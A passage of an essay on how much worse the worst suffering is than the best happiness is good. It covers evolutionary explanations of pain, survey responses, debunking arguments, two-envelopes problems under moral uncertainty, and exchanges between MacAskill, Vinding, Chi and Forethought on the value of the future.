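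The gamble a person would accept depends heavily on how they picture hell. One reader said that some depictions sounded fairly entertaining and that he would need only about a 60% chance of heaven to risk them, but that he would want nearly 100% for the worst depictions. The formula for converting gambles gives him an r of 1.5 in the first case and an extremely large r in the second.

A self-selected sample can show that some people hold a view, but not how common the view is, and followers of a blog about ethics and science may differ from other people in these attitudes. The answers also depended on the question. The author expected people to have a general preference for either suffering or oblivion, which would also show up in questions about a life of non-stop work at McDonald's or a long unhappy life. The answers did correlate, but not strongly. Happier people were slightly more willing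 to accept suffering to avoid oblivion, so the results may partly reflect how respondents' own lives were going. Respondents were also told to choose selfishly, so their answers are about their own fate, not the value of a future with billions of people in it.

In the discussion under Chi's post, one participant thought they would spend a year in the worst possible hell to get a year in the greatest possible heaven. Another would refuse the year in hell even for a thousand years of heaven. The first guessed that value changes little towards the extremes, while the second thought that suffering keeps getting worse far beyond the point where a person wants only to cease to exist. The second suspected that the first had never suffered badly enough to know, and the first replied that nobody can communicate their range of experience to anyone else.

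### Why evolution might favour strong pain

The usual explanation for an imbalance between human pain and pleasure starts from reproduction. Suppose an animal can expect to have five more offspring. A fatal injury would reduce that number to zero, while a successful mating might add 0.5. If the strength of a feeling is proportional to the change in expected offspring, the worst pain will be ten times as strong as the pleasure of mating.

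In his reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding considers an objection to the first step. A very powerful man might have a huge number of children, so great success could affect reproduction more than death does. Vinding answers that such success takes many separate acts, each adding only a little, whereas a single death prevents them all. Since feelings guide behaviour from moment to moment, the relevant comparison is between single events.

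The example also assumes that an ordinary day feels neutral. Reducing Suffering reports a possible explanation from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Feelings use energy, so it would be efficient to reserve them for unusual events. If most days make no difference to reproduction, total feeling stays low when those days feel neutral. Rare disasters then produce strong pain, and common small successes produce mild pleasure.

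It is less clear why pain has to be so extreme. Once a pain is strong enough to make an animal stop everything else it is doing, more of it can't improve the response and may leave the animal unable to act. Alonso and Schuck-Paim suggest that intense pain may override hunger, mating and other drives more reliably than mild pain would, and that a wider range of pain may help an animal tell minor harm from severe harm. But lasting pain can interfere with feeding, reproduction and immunity, and finer distinctions among milder pains might be enough to tell harms apart. So the difference in reproductive stakes is a reason to expect pain to be stronger than pleasure, but we can't infer from it how much stronger.

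Christiano (2020), in *Hedonic asymmetries*, offers a different explanation, based on errors in reward systems. An agent that learns from rewards might have a hundred activities to choose from, most of them about equally useful. If a useful activity wrongly gets a very low reward, the agent loses little by doing something else. But the agent may spend the rest of its life on a useless activity that wrongly gets a very high reward. Natural selection therefore has to remove wrongly high rewards much more thoroughly than wrongly low ones. Boredom and a dislike of meaningless pleasures may be general defences against such high rewards.

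The AI researcher Len Schubert, quoted on Reducing Suffering, gives an example of how easily such errors arise. Designers want a robot to look after its injuries, so they make it enjoy treating a damaged leg, which gives it a reason to damage the leg. If they reward it for narrowly escaping injury, it has a reason to seek out danger. Punishing the robot when it is injured avoids both problems.

Like Shulman's earlier remark about shortcuts, Christiano's argument implies that pleasure will be hard to produce artificially and pain will be easy. It also implies that pain will be hard to switch off, since an animal that could cancel its own pain would ignore its injuries. This could all be true even if the strongest pleasure a brain could support is intense, because that pleasure might be hard to reach.

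Christiano recognises a limit to this argument. Wrongly low rewards do little harm only if the agent has alternatives. An animal that found its only source of food disgusting would starve, so natural selection has to correct some wrongly low rewards too. But animals usually have many other things they can do, so this exception seems fairly small.

Christiano thinks his account is relatively optimistic. If it is right, a very good world is difficult to create because people inherited defences against easy pleasure, and people may eventually learn to get around those defences. He accepts that evolution might have found a solution that no designer could improve on, in which case nothing could be as good as the worst outcomes are bad. He thinks this is unlikely because natural selection only had to stop our ancestors from finding shortcuts, and they were much less capable than future engineers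 will be.

His account is also relevant to the argument from complexity, which depends on the premise that simple pleasure is much less good than equally intense pain is bad. If people inherited a distaste for easy, meaningless pleasure because that distaste kept their ancestors busy, they would tend to accept the premise whether or not it was true.

### Whether an evolved intuition can be trusted

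Defenders of symmetry use these explanations to question the intuition that agony is worse than bliss is good. Reducing Suffering's *is my suffering focus a bias* describes the objection that the worst suffering can be much more intense than the best pleasure in humans, but need not be in artificial minds. The intuition may therefore reflect a difference in intensity that future minds won't share.

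This is a good objection to an intuition that comes from comparing human extremes. It doesn't affect Tomasik, whose priority for preventing extreme suffering doesn't rest on a difference in intensity. In a reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding argues that the same is true of many other people. He quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who still gives priority to suffering when he compares it with happiness of similar or clearly greater intensity. If someone gives mild pains priority over strong pleasures, the limits of human pleasure can't explain that judgement.

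However, evolution could have affected how much people care about a pain as well as how intense it is. An animal that cared three times as much about a small injury as about an equally intense small pleasure might have left more descendants. The comparison at familiar intensities would then have the same bias as the one at the extremes. Vinding's own statement of the objection covers both feeling and valuing, but this reply addresses only feeling.

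He also points out that most people have never felt anything close to either the greatest possible pleasure or the worst possible suffering. We don't know which they have come nearer to, so we can't infer that more experience would move their views towards symmetry.

Vinding's earlier point that the will to live may bias people towards symmetry draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who calls the drive to go on existing our deepest bias. The 69 people who would accept certain hell may be an example, if they understood the question. Vinding suggests two other biases. People use positive and negative numbers for almost everything, so they may assume that experiences must have positive values to match the negative ones. They may also think something is valuable in itself when it is only useful for relieving suffering.

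This kind of bias is hard to avoid by looking at what people do, as an exchange under Chi's post shows. One commenter argued that the rarity of suicide is some evidence that people overstate how bad the suffering in their own lives is. The reply was that evolution would make suicide rare whether people's experiences were mostly good or mostly bad. That seems right, since an animal that killed itself whenever its future looked bad would leave few descendants. But the reply only removes evidence that life is good, without providing any that it is bad.

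Christiano argues that the aversion to intense suffering and the wish to survive have similar evolutionary origins, so neither is a better guide to moral facts than the other. If so, explaining where these intuitions came from cannot discredit one without discrediting the other. Discrediting both would not support symmetry, because the claim that equal intensities count equally is also a moral judgement, and someone who discards every judgement with an evolutionary origin would need another reason to believe it.

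Philosophers call arguments of this kind "evolutionary debunking arguments". Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, describes the general version, which says that people have moral and evaluative beliefs because such thinking helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, not because the beliefs are ever true. This version casts doubt on the belief that pain is bad at all, so a defender of symmetry who wants to reject only the extra weight given to suffering needs a narrower argument.

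It isn't easy to limit an evolutionary argument to only some moral views. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines moral views that favour oneself or one's family but leaves the principle of universal benevolence intact. Kahane replies in *Evolution and Impartiality* that if their argument works against partiality, it also works against the conviction that suffering is bad, which evolution can explain just as well. If that conviction can be protected, he argues, the argument against partiality fails.

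A similar problem arises for anyone who uses evolution to defend w = 1. They might reply that we know pain is bad from feeling it, not from an evolved belief. But people in intense pain seem to learn from the same experience that it is very bad, perhaps worse than any pleasure they have known is good. A defender of symmetry would have to trust the experience as evidence that pain is bad but not as evidence of how bad it is. There may be a reason to do so, because judging how bad it is requires comparing it with another experience, and memory and imagination are unreliable at this. That unreliability makes estimates of w uncertain, whether they are below 1 or above.

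### Minds that evolution did not shape

Human experience shows that some intensities of pleasure and pain are possible, but not how intense either could become. If the worst human agony is ten times as intense as the greatest human bliss, a designer who could copy a human brain could reproduce that ratio. But if better engineering could make pleasure 50 times as intense as the greatest human bliss, and pain only 5 times as intense as the worst human agony, the two extremes would be equal. If it could strengthen only pain, the ratio would be higher than ten. The human ratio is compatible with both possibilities, so it doesn't settle whether H = D.

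The same evidence does show that evolved limits can change. One example is the reversal in patients on dopamine drugs. Another is Jo Cameron, a retired schoolteacher who said childbirth felt like a tickle. She has a mutation that affects the breakdown of anandamide, a chemical involved in pain and mood. In the Mechanical Turk survey, by contrast, roughly a third of the women named childbirth among their worst experiences. If one mutation can make so much difference, the human range of pain is a poor guide to what even a slightly altered brain would feel.

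Intense pain has biological drawbacks, so natural selection tends to limit it in animals. Alonso and Schuck-Paim think artificial minds could avoid these drawbacks. A computer program has none of them unless someone builds them in, so its suffering could be unlimited or never stop. Its pleasure would also be free of biological limits. But a larger penalty signal does not necessarily mean more pain. They note that current AI systems learn from rewards and penalties, but that there is no evidence these systems feel either.

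Human evidence is more useful for predicting what future minds will be like if nobody sets out to maximise their feelings. Minds copied from human brains would start with human limits, including any imbalance between pleasure and pain. Vinding argues that competition might also keep intense suffering useful. But competition rewards fast, reliable responses to danger, and more intense pain is only one way to produce them. According to Alonso and Schuck-Paim, designers of artificial systems could use the alternatives directly. Whether they would do so depends on how much they care about the minds they make and on what the alternatives cost, and research on human pleasure and pain can't settle either question.

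## Choosing a ratio when no view is certain

Chi argues that r = 1 is not a fair compromise for someone who can't decide between these positions, because uncertainty pushes r above 1. In her experience, people most often guess that the best happiness and the worst suffering are equal in size, but when they doubt this, they tend to suspect that the suffering is larger. She thinks hardly anyone expects the happiness to be larger. For example, a person might give a 70% chance to r = 1 and a 30% chance to r = 10. The average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, even though they think r = 1 is most likely.

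Public opinion seems to lean the same way, though it is a poor guide to the size of r. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola and colleagues asked people online what share of a population would have to be happy for their happiness to outweigh the suffering of the rest. When the happy people felt the best bliss imaginable and the rest felt the worst suffering imaginable, the typical answer was 72%, which implies that the suffering is about 2.6 times as bad as the bliss is good. But participants wanted 62% in bliss even when the others were only mildly unhappy. Read literally, that implies that mild unhappiness is 1.6 times as bad as the best imaginable bliss is good, which almost nobody believes. In a pilot that asked about pressing a button to create a new world, the median answer rose to 100 happy people for each suffering one.

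Chi's second argument is that people disagree more about what is good than about what is bad. Some value only happiness, while others also value justice or diversity, but almost everyone thinks suffering is bad. Suppose three accounts of the good are equally likely, and a future built around one of them is worth 1 on that account and 0.2 on the other two. Its expected value is about 0.47. If a future of pure agony is worth −1 on all three accounts, r is about 2.1, even though r is 1 on each account taken alone.

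The effect is smaller if one future can satisfy several accounts. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If such a future were worth 0.8 on every account, r would be only 1.25.

### The two-envelopes problem

The average of 3.7 has a flaw that is easiest to see in an old puzzle. One envelope holds twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. If yours holds x, the other seems equally likely to hold 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so apparently you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is that x is the smaller amount in one case and the larger amount in the other, so the average mixes two units.

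The same thing happens with r. Suppose the commenter who put r at a million in 2017 comes to think there is a 25% chance that the extremes are equal. If he fixes the value of the best future at 1, the worst is on average 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1,000,000, or about 750,000 times as bad as the best is good. If he keeps the same beliefs but fixes the worst future at −1, the best is worth either 1 or a millionth, which averages about 0.25, so the worst is about 4 times as bad.

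This is why Christiano wanted to divide one expected value by another instead of averaging the ratios. He was right, but this method gives a definite answer only if the unit means the same thing under every hypothesis.

Suppose we measure pain and pleasure in toothaches, and a pleasure is worth one toothache if it exactly makes up for one. The commenter has a 75% credence that the worst agony is as bad as a million toothaches while the best bliss makes up for only one. The other 25% is on the extremes being equal, and the ratio of expected agony to expected bliss depends on why they would be equal. If engineers could make bliss as strong as agony, both are worth a million toothaches. Expected agony is then 1,000,000 and expected bliss about 250,000, so the ratio is 4. If agony turns out to be as weak as bliss, both are worth one toothache, and the ratio is 750,000.

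The choice of ratio therefore depends on why the extremes would be equal. Shulman argues that designers could raise pleasure to the level of the worst pain, which is the first case. Someone who doubts a large ratio because of this argument should use 4.

Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* explains that this solution works for doubts about facts but not for doubts about values. A person who has settled values but is unsure how strong certain feelings are can measure every possibility in the same unit. If they are unsure which values to hold, each moral view has its own unit. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change what that view recommends, so there is no correct rate for converting its units into another's.

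In the essay's example, Jim has a fairly pain-free childhood, develops cancer at 23 and dies after several months of suffering. A traditional utilitarian thinks his life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, while someone who gives suffering more weight thinks the reverse. If his happiness is worth +10 on both views, his suffering is worth −1 on the first and −100 on the second. With equal credence in each, his life is worth (9 − 90)/2 = −40.5. If his suffering is instead worth −1 on both views, his happiness is worth +10 on the first and +0.1 on the second, and his life is worth (9 − 0.9)/2 = +4.05. So whether Jim's life was good on balance depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

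The milder case, with 70% on r = 1 and 30% on r = 10, is less sensitive to the unit. With the best future fixed, the average was 3.7. With the worst future fixed, the best is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, so r is about 1.4. Chi is therefore right about the direction of the asymmetry, but its size remains open.

Even the direction of the asymmetry depends on giving almost no credence to ratios below 1. Suppose this person moves three percentage points of credence from r = 1 to r = 0.1, where the best future is ten times as good as the worst is bad. With the best future fixed, the average stays at about 3.7. With the worst fixed, the best is worth 0.67 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 10 = 1 on average, so r falls to 1. By one commenter's count, about 10% of respondents to the Slate Star Codex survey would choose a less than 50% chance of heaven, with hell otherwise, over certain oblivion. Even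 if only a third of them really believe that heaven is better than hell is bad, that minority of about 3% could be enough to cancel the asymmetry.

### Looking for a common scale

One solution is to use the experiences we know best as the unit. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes this for comparing humans with other animals. People care about their own pain because of how it feels, and they wouldn't care less if they learned that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion. Human pain can therefore serve as the fixed unit, and uncertainty about chickens becomes factual uncertainty about the extent to which they have similar experiences. If a chicken's interests are equally likely to count 1% as much as a human's or not at all, their expected weight is 0.5% of a human's. If the chicken were the unit instead, a human's expected weight would be infinite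 or undefined, because the chicken's weight might be zero.

The proposal is fairly convincing for chickens but doesn't settle r, because pleasure and pain are both human experiences and either could be the unit. The post discusses this kind of difficulty. If an unpleasant feeling is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as a given preference, each has 1.25 times the expected importance of the other when the other is the unit. The suggested remedy is to do the calculation separately for each possible unit and use some other method to resolve the remaining disagreements.

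Another approach is to rescale the moral views so that some quantity is the same for all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several quantities, including the value of the best future, the badness of the worst, the distance between the two, and the standard deviation of value across possible futures. The table gives the resulting r for three sets of credences. The last row assumes equal credence in each of the three views they compare for illustration. The standard deviations are for the running example, where the best future has a 10% chance, the worst has a 1% chance and everything else is worth zero.

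| Credences | Same best future | Same worst future | Same distance from worst to best | Same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on r = 1, 30% on r = 10 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 25% on r = 1, 75% on r = 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Two thirds on r = 1, one third on r = 10,000 | 3,334 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Giving every view the same distance from worst to best is equivalent to averaging the views' break-even probabilities. On a view with r = 1, a gamble between the best and worst futures breaks even at a 50% chance of the best, and on a view with r = 10, at about 91%. With credences of 70% and 30% in these views, the average is 62%, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7. Extreme views can't dominate this average, because no break-even probability can exceed 100%.

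However, Reducing Suffering points out that this method tends to favour selfishness. Someone unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals can usually get much closer to the best possible outcome for one person than for every animal on Earth, so they would usually act on the selfish view. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods in the table because they make a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. On views without a ceiling, the billionfold increase in the estimated size of the reachable universe made the best future a billion times better. If that future's value has to stay at 1, a single happy life becomes worth a billionth as much as before, and these views would have almost no influence on ordinary decisions.

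They find it more plausible to give every view the same standard deviation, since then no view has higher stakes in general than another. But the result depends on how likely each future is. In the first row of the table, lowering the chance of the worst future from 1% to 0.1% raises r from 2.0 to 3.1. It is odd for an estimate of how bad a future would be to rise because that future has become less likely.

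Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing views two at a time. A view with no limits on value and a view that limits only goodness agree about every choice that involves only suffering, so it is natural to give the worst future the same badness on both. The view that limits only goodness also agrees with a view that limits both goodness and badness about choices between good futures, so it is natural to give the best future the same value on those two. With their illustrative numbers, the best and worst futures are then worth 10,000 and −10,000 on the view without limits, 1 and −10,000 on the view that limits only goodness, and 1 and −1 on the view that limits both. Averaging across the three views gives an r of about 2.

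The last row of the table also has an r of 2, but the two methods can still lead to very different choices, because r doesn't measure how futures between the extremes compare. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a choice between a safe option and a bold one. The safe option has a 90% chance of a wonderful society confined to the solar system, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

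Suppose we have equal credence in the three views and the dystopia is as bad as the worst future. If the best future has the same value on every view, the safe option is worth 0.53 and the bold one about −333. On the pairwise scale, the safe option is worth about 168 and the bold one about 1,667.

### Views with no finite ratio

Lexical and minimalist views make the problem with these averages worse. Mogensen's premises, for example, imply that no amount of happiness makes up for a tortured life. If the best future is fixed at 1, any credence in such a view, even one in a million, makes the expected ratio infinite. If the worst future is fixed at −1, the view adds nothing to the expected value of the best future. With the remaining credence all on r = 1, 1% on the lexical view then raises r to 1.01, 50% raises it to 2 and 90% raises it to 10. A minimalist view, on which the best future is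 worth zero, has the same effect. So the choice of unit determines whether a small credence in either kind of view makes the ratio infinite or barely changes it.

MacAskill thinks lexical views have major problems, one of which involves probability. If preventing one life of suffering matters more than any number of blissful lives, it seems that preventing even a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of such a life matters more than guaranteeing a trillion lives of bliss. Vinding replies that this argument mixes up a question about value with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities. He would compare certainties instead, and he thinks it reasonable to prevent one lifetime of the worst torture rather than create any number of blissful lives. Separating the two is fair when the question is whether the lexical view is true. But someone unsure about the view can't avoid the puzzle, because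 they have to decide how much weight to give a small probability that it is true.

Fixing the badness of the worst future keeps the influence of these views small, but any credence in the mirror-image view, on which enough ecstasy outweighs any amount of suffering, would then push r to zero. Giving every view the same distance from worst to best prevents either extreme from dominating the average. A 10% credence in a lexical view, with the rest on r = 1, then gives an r of about 1.2. Besides the problems with selfishness and the size of the universe, this method has the drawback of treating an hour of agony as a finite loss that happiness could make up for, which the lexical view rules out.

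A cruder method is to use the median. Changing the unit doesn't affect it, and a small credence in an infinite ratio can't move it far. But the median doesn't account for how much is at stake. With 51% on r = 1 and 49% on r = 1,000,000, the median is 1, and shifting two percentage points from the first to the second makes it 1,000,000. Ignoring every view below some minimum credence has a similar problem, since any cutoff, such as 1%, is arbitrary.

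Reducing Suffering favors a moral parliament, in which delegates for each view bargain with influence proportional to the credence in that view. A donor with $1,000 and a 10% credence in a lexical view might spend $100 on preventing extreme suffering and allocate the rest according to the other views. This avoids converting one view's units into another's. But it doesn't produce a value for r, and it works best when the thing in dispute can be divided, like a budget. Whether humanity should survive can't be divided, so the delegates could compromise on it only by trading concessions on other issues.

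### MacAskill's estimate

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that the worst possible world is much worse than the best is good, so the future needs considerably more good than bad in it to be worth having. He also thinks that reasonable moral uncertainty leads to this kind of asymmetry. He still expects the value of the future to be positive, because he thinks the best futures are much more likely than the worst.

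His reason is that people use resources to get good things for themselves and sometimes for others, so it is easy to explain why a rich civilisation would produce a lot of good. Most bad outcomes are side effects of pursuing something else, as when people accept a painful operation for the sake of their health. Sadism exists but is rare, and explanations of why a civilisation would devote most of its resources to misery tend to be convoluted.

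By the break-even rule, this is enough only if the best future is more than r times as likely as the worst. Even a modest difference in what people aim for might be enough if r is 10, but if r is 10,000, sadists, fanatics and extortionists would have to be extremely unlikely to gain control. We can't conclude that just from observing that few people want misery.

Vinding mainly criticises the book for not justifying its assumption that happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. A vast civilisation would probably contain an enormous number of beings in agony, even if they were a tiny minority. He asks whether any amount of good could make up for the constant, extreme suffering of trillions of beings. MacAskill answered that he had argued for an asymmetry, in which the worst world is much worse than the best is good. Vinding replied that this still doesn't address whether goods can outweigh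 such suffering.

That reply is correct, since a finite r assumes that enough good can outweigh the bad. How much it weakens MacAskill's estimate depends on which future's value is held fixed. If the badness of the worst future is fixed, a 50% credence that nothing outweighs agony only doubles an r of 1. But a 1% credence in that view is enough to overturn the estimate if the value of the best future is fixed instead.

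Vinding also objects to how the book handles uncertainty about creating new people. MacAskill concludes that a new life makes the world better if its well-being is above a low but positive level. Vinding argues that this analysis leaves out views on which creating happy people adds no value, and that including them could raise that level substantially.

Another reader of the book accepted that the best future is likelier than the worst but thought MacAskill had neglected the futures in between. MacAskill had presented the comparison of extremes as only a way to make some progress on the question. Where nobody directs resources towards anything, evolution can still fill worlds with animals whose lives contain more pain than pleasure, and a civilisation that spreads through space may spread such life too. In the running example with r = 5, survival is worth 0.05B if the futures in between count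 as zero. Those futures have a combined probability of 89%, so an average value below about −0.056B would be enough to make survival worse than extinction.

### How likely the best and worst futures are

In the Forethought essays, the best futures look harder to reach than MacAskill's argument about motives might suggest. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that near-best futures, those at least 90% as good as the best feasible one, are a narrow target. A civilisation could be rich, free and happy and still miss most of the value it could have had, perhaps because it mistreats digital minds, misunderstands well-being or stays small.

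They illustrate this with the multiplicative model described earlier, using independent factors that are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth only about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* extends the model to hundreds of factors, where the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. That would make improving the future far more important than ensuring survival.

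The model has no bad futures, since a product of positive numbers can't be negative. With five factors, adding a 1% chance of the worst future at r = 1 lowers the average from about 0.03 to about 0.02. If the average good future were worth 10⁻²⁰, survival would have positive expected value only if the chance of the worst future were below about 10⁻²⁰. So the more demanding someone is about what counts as a great future, the more the value of survival depends on tiny chances of terrible ones.

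A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because people design them. People could aim for the best future in the same way, but *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt that most of them would come to agree on what is best and be motivated to pursue it. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any goal, and that agreement may break down once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it values. Greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic, either. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn.

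Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people wanted only a happy society on a modest scale, they could have the Milky Way, and a minority of total utilitarians could use all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose, and it can't advance a moral view that nobody with power holds.

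These considerations changed MacAskill's estimate. In 2022, he expected a surviving humanity to achieve less than 1% of the value it could. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5–10%. If r is large, a small change in the probability of the worst future could cancel even this estimate. At r = 10, moving one percentage point of probability from a neutral future to the worst one subtracts 10% of the best future's value.

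The best and worst possible futures are both narrow targets, and neither is likely to happen by accident. It therefore matters a great deal that more people aim at good outcomes than at bad ones, which supports MacAskill's claim about the two extremes. But people who aim at the good may aim at many different things, while almost everyone agrees that agony is bad, so anyone who wanted to create something terrible could easily decide what to create.

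Threats give people a reason to cause extreme harm deliberately. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to torture vast numbers of them to extract resources from someone who cares about them. Because carrying out the threat would be deliberate, we can't dismiss this risk on the grounds that most bad outcomes are side effects. If executed threats used 1% of all resources as harmfully as possible, and the rest went to the best uses, the future would be worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of the best at r = 1. At r = 100, it would be worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. Forethought says it has not looked into threats in much depth and that little has been published about them, partly because spreading such research could make threats more likely.
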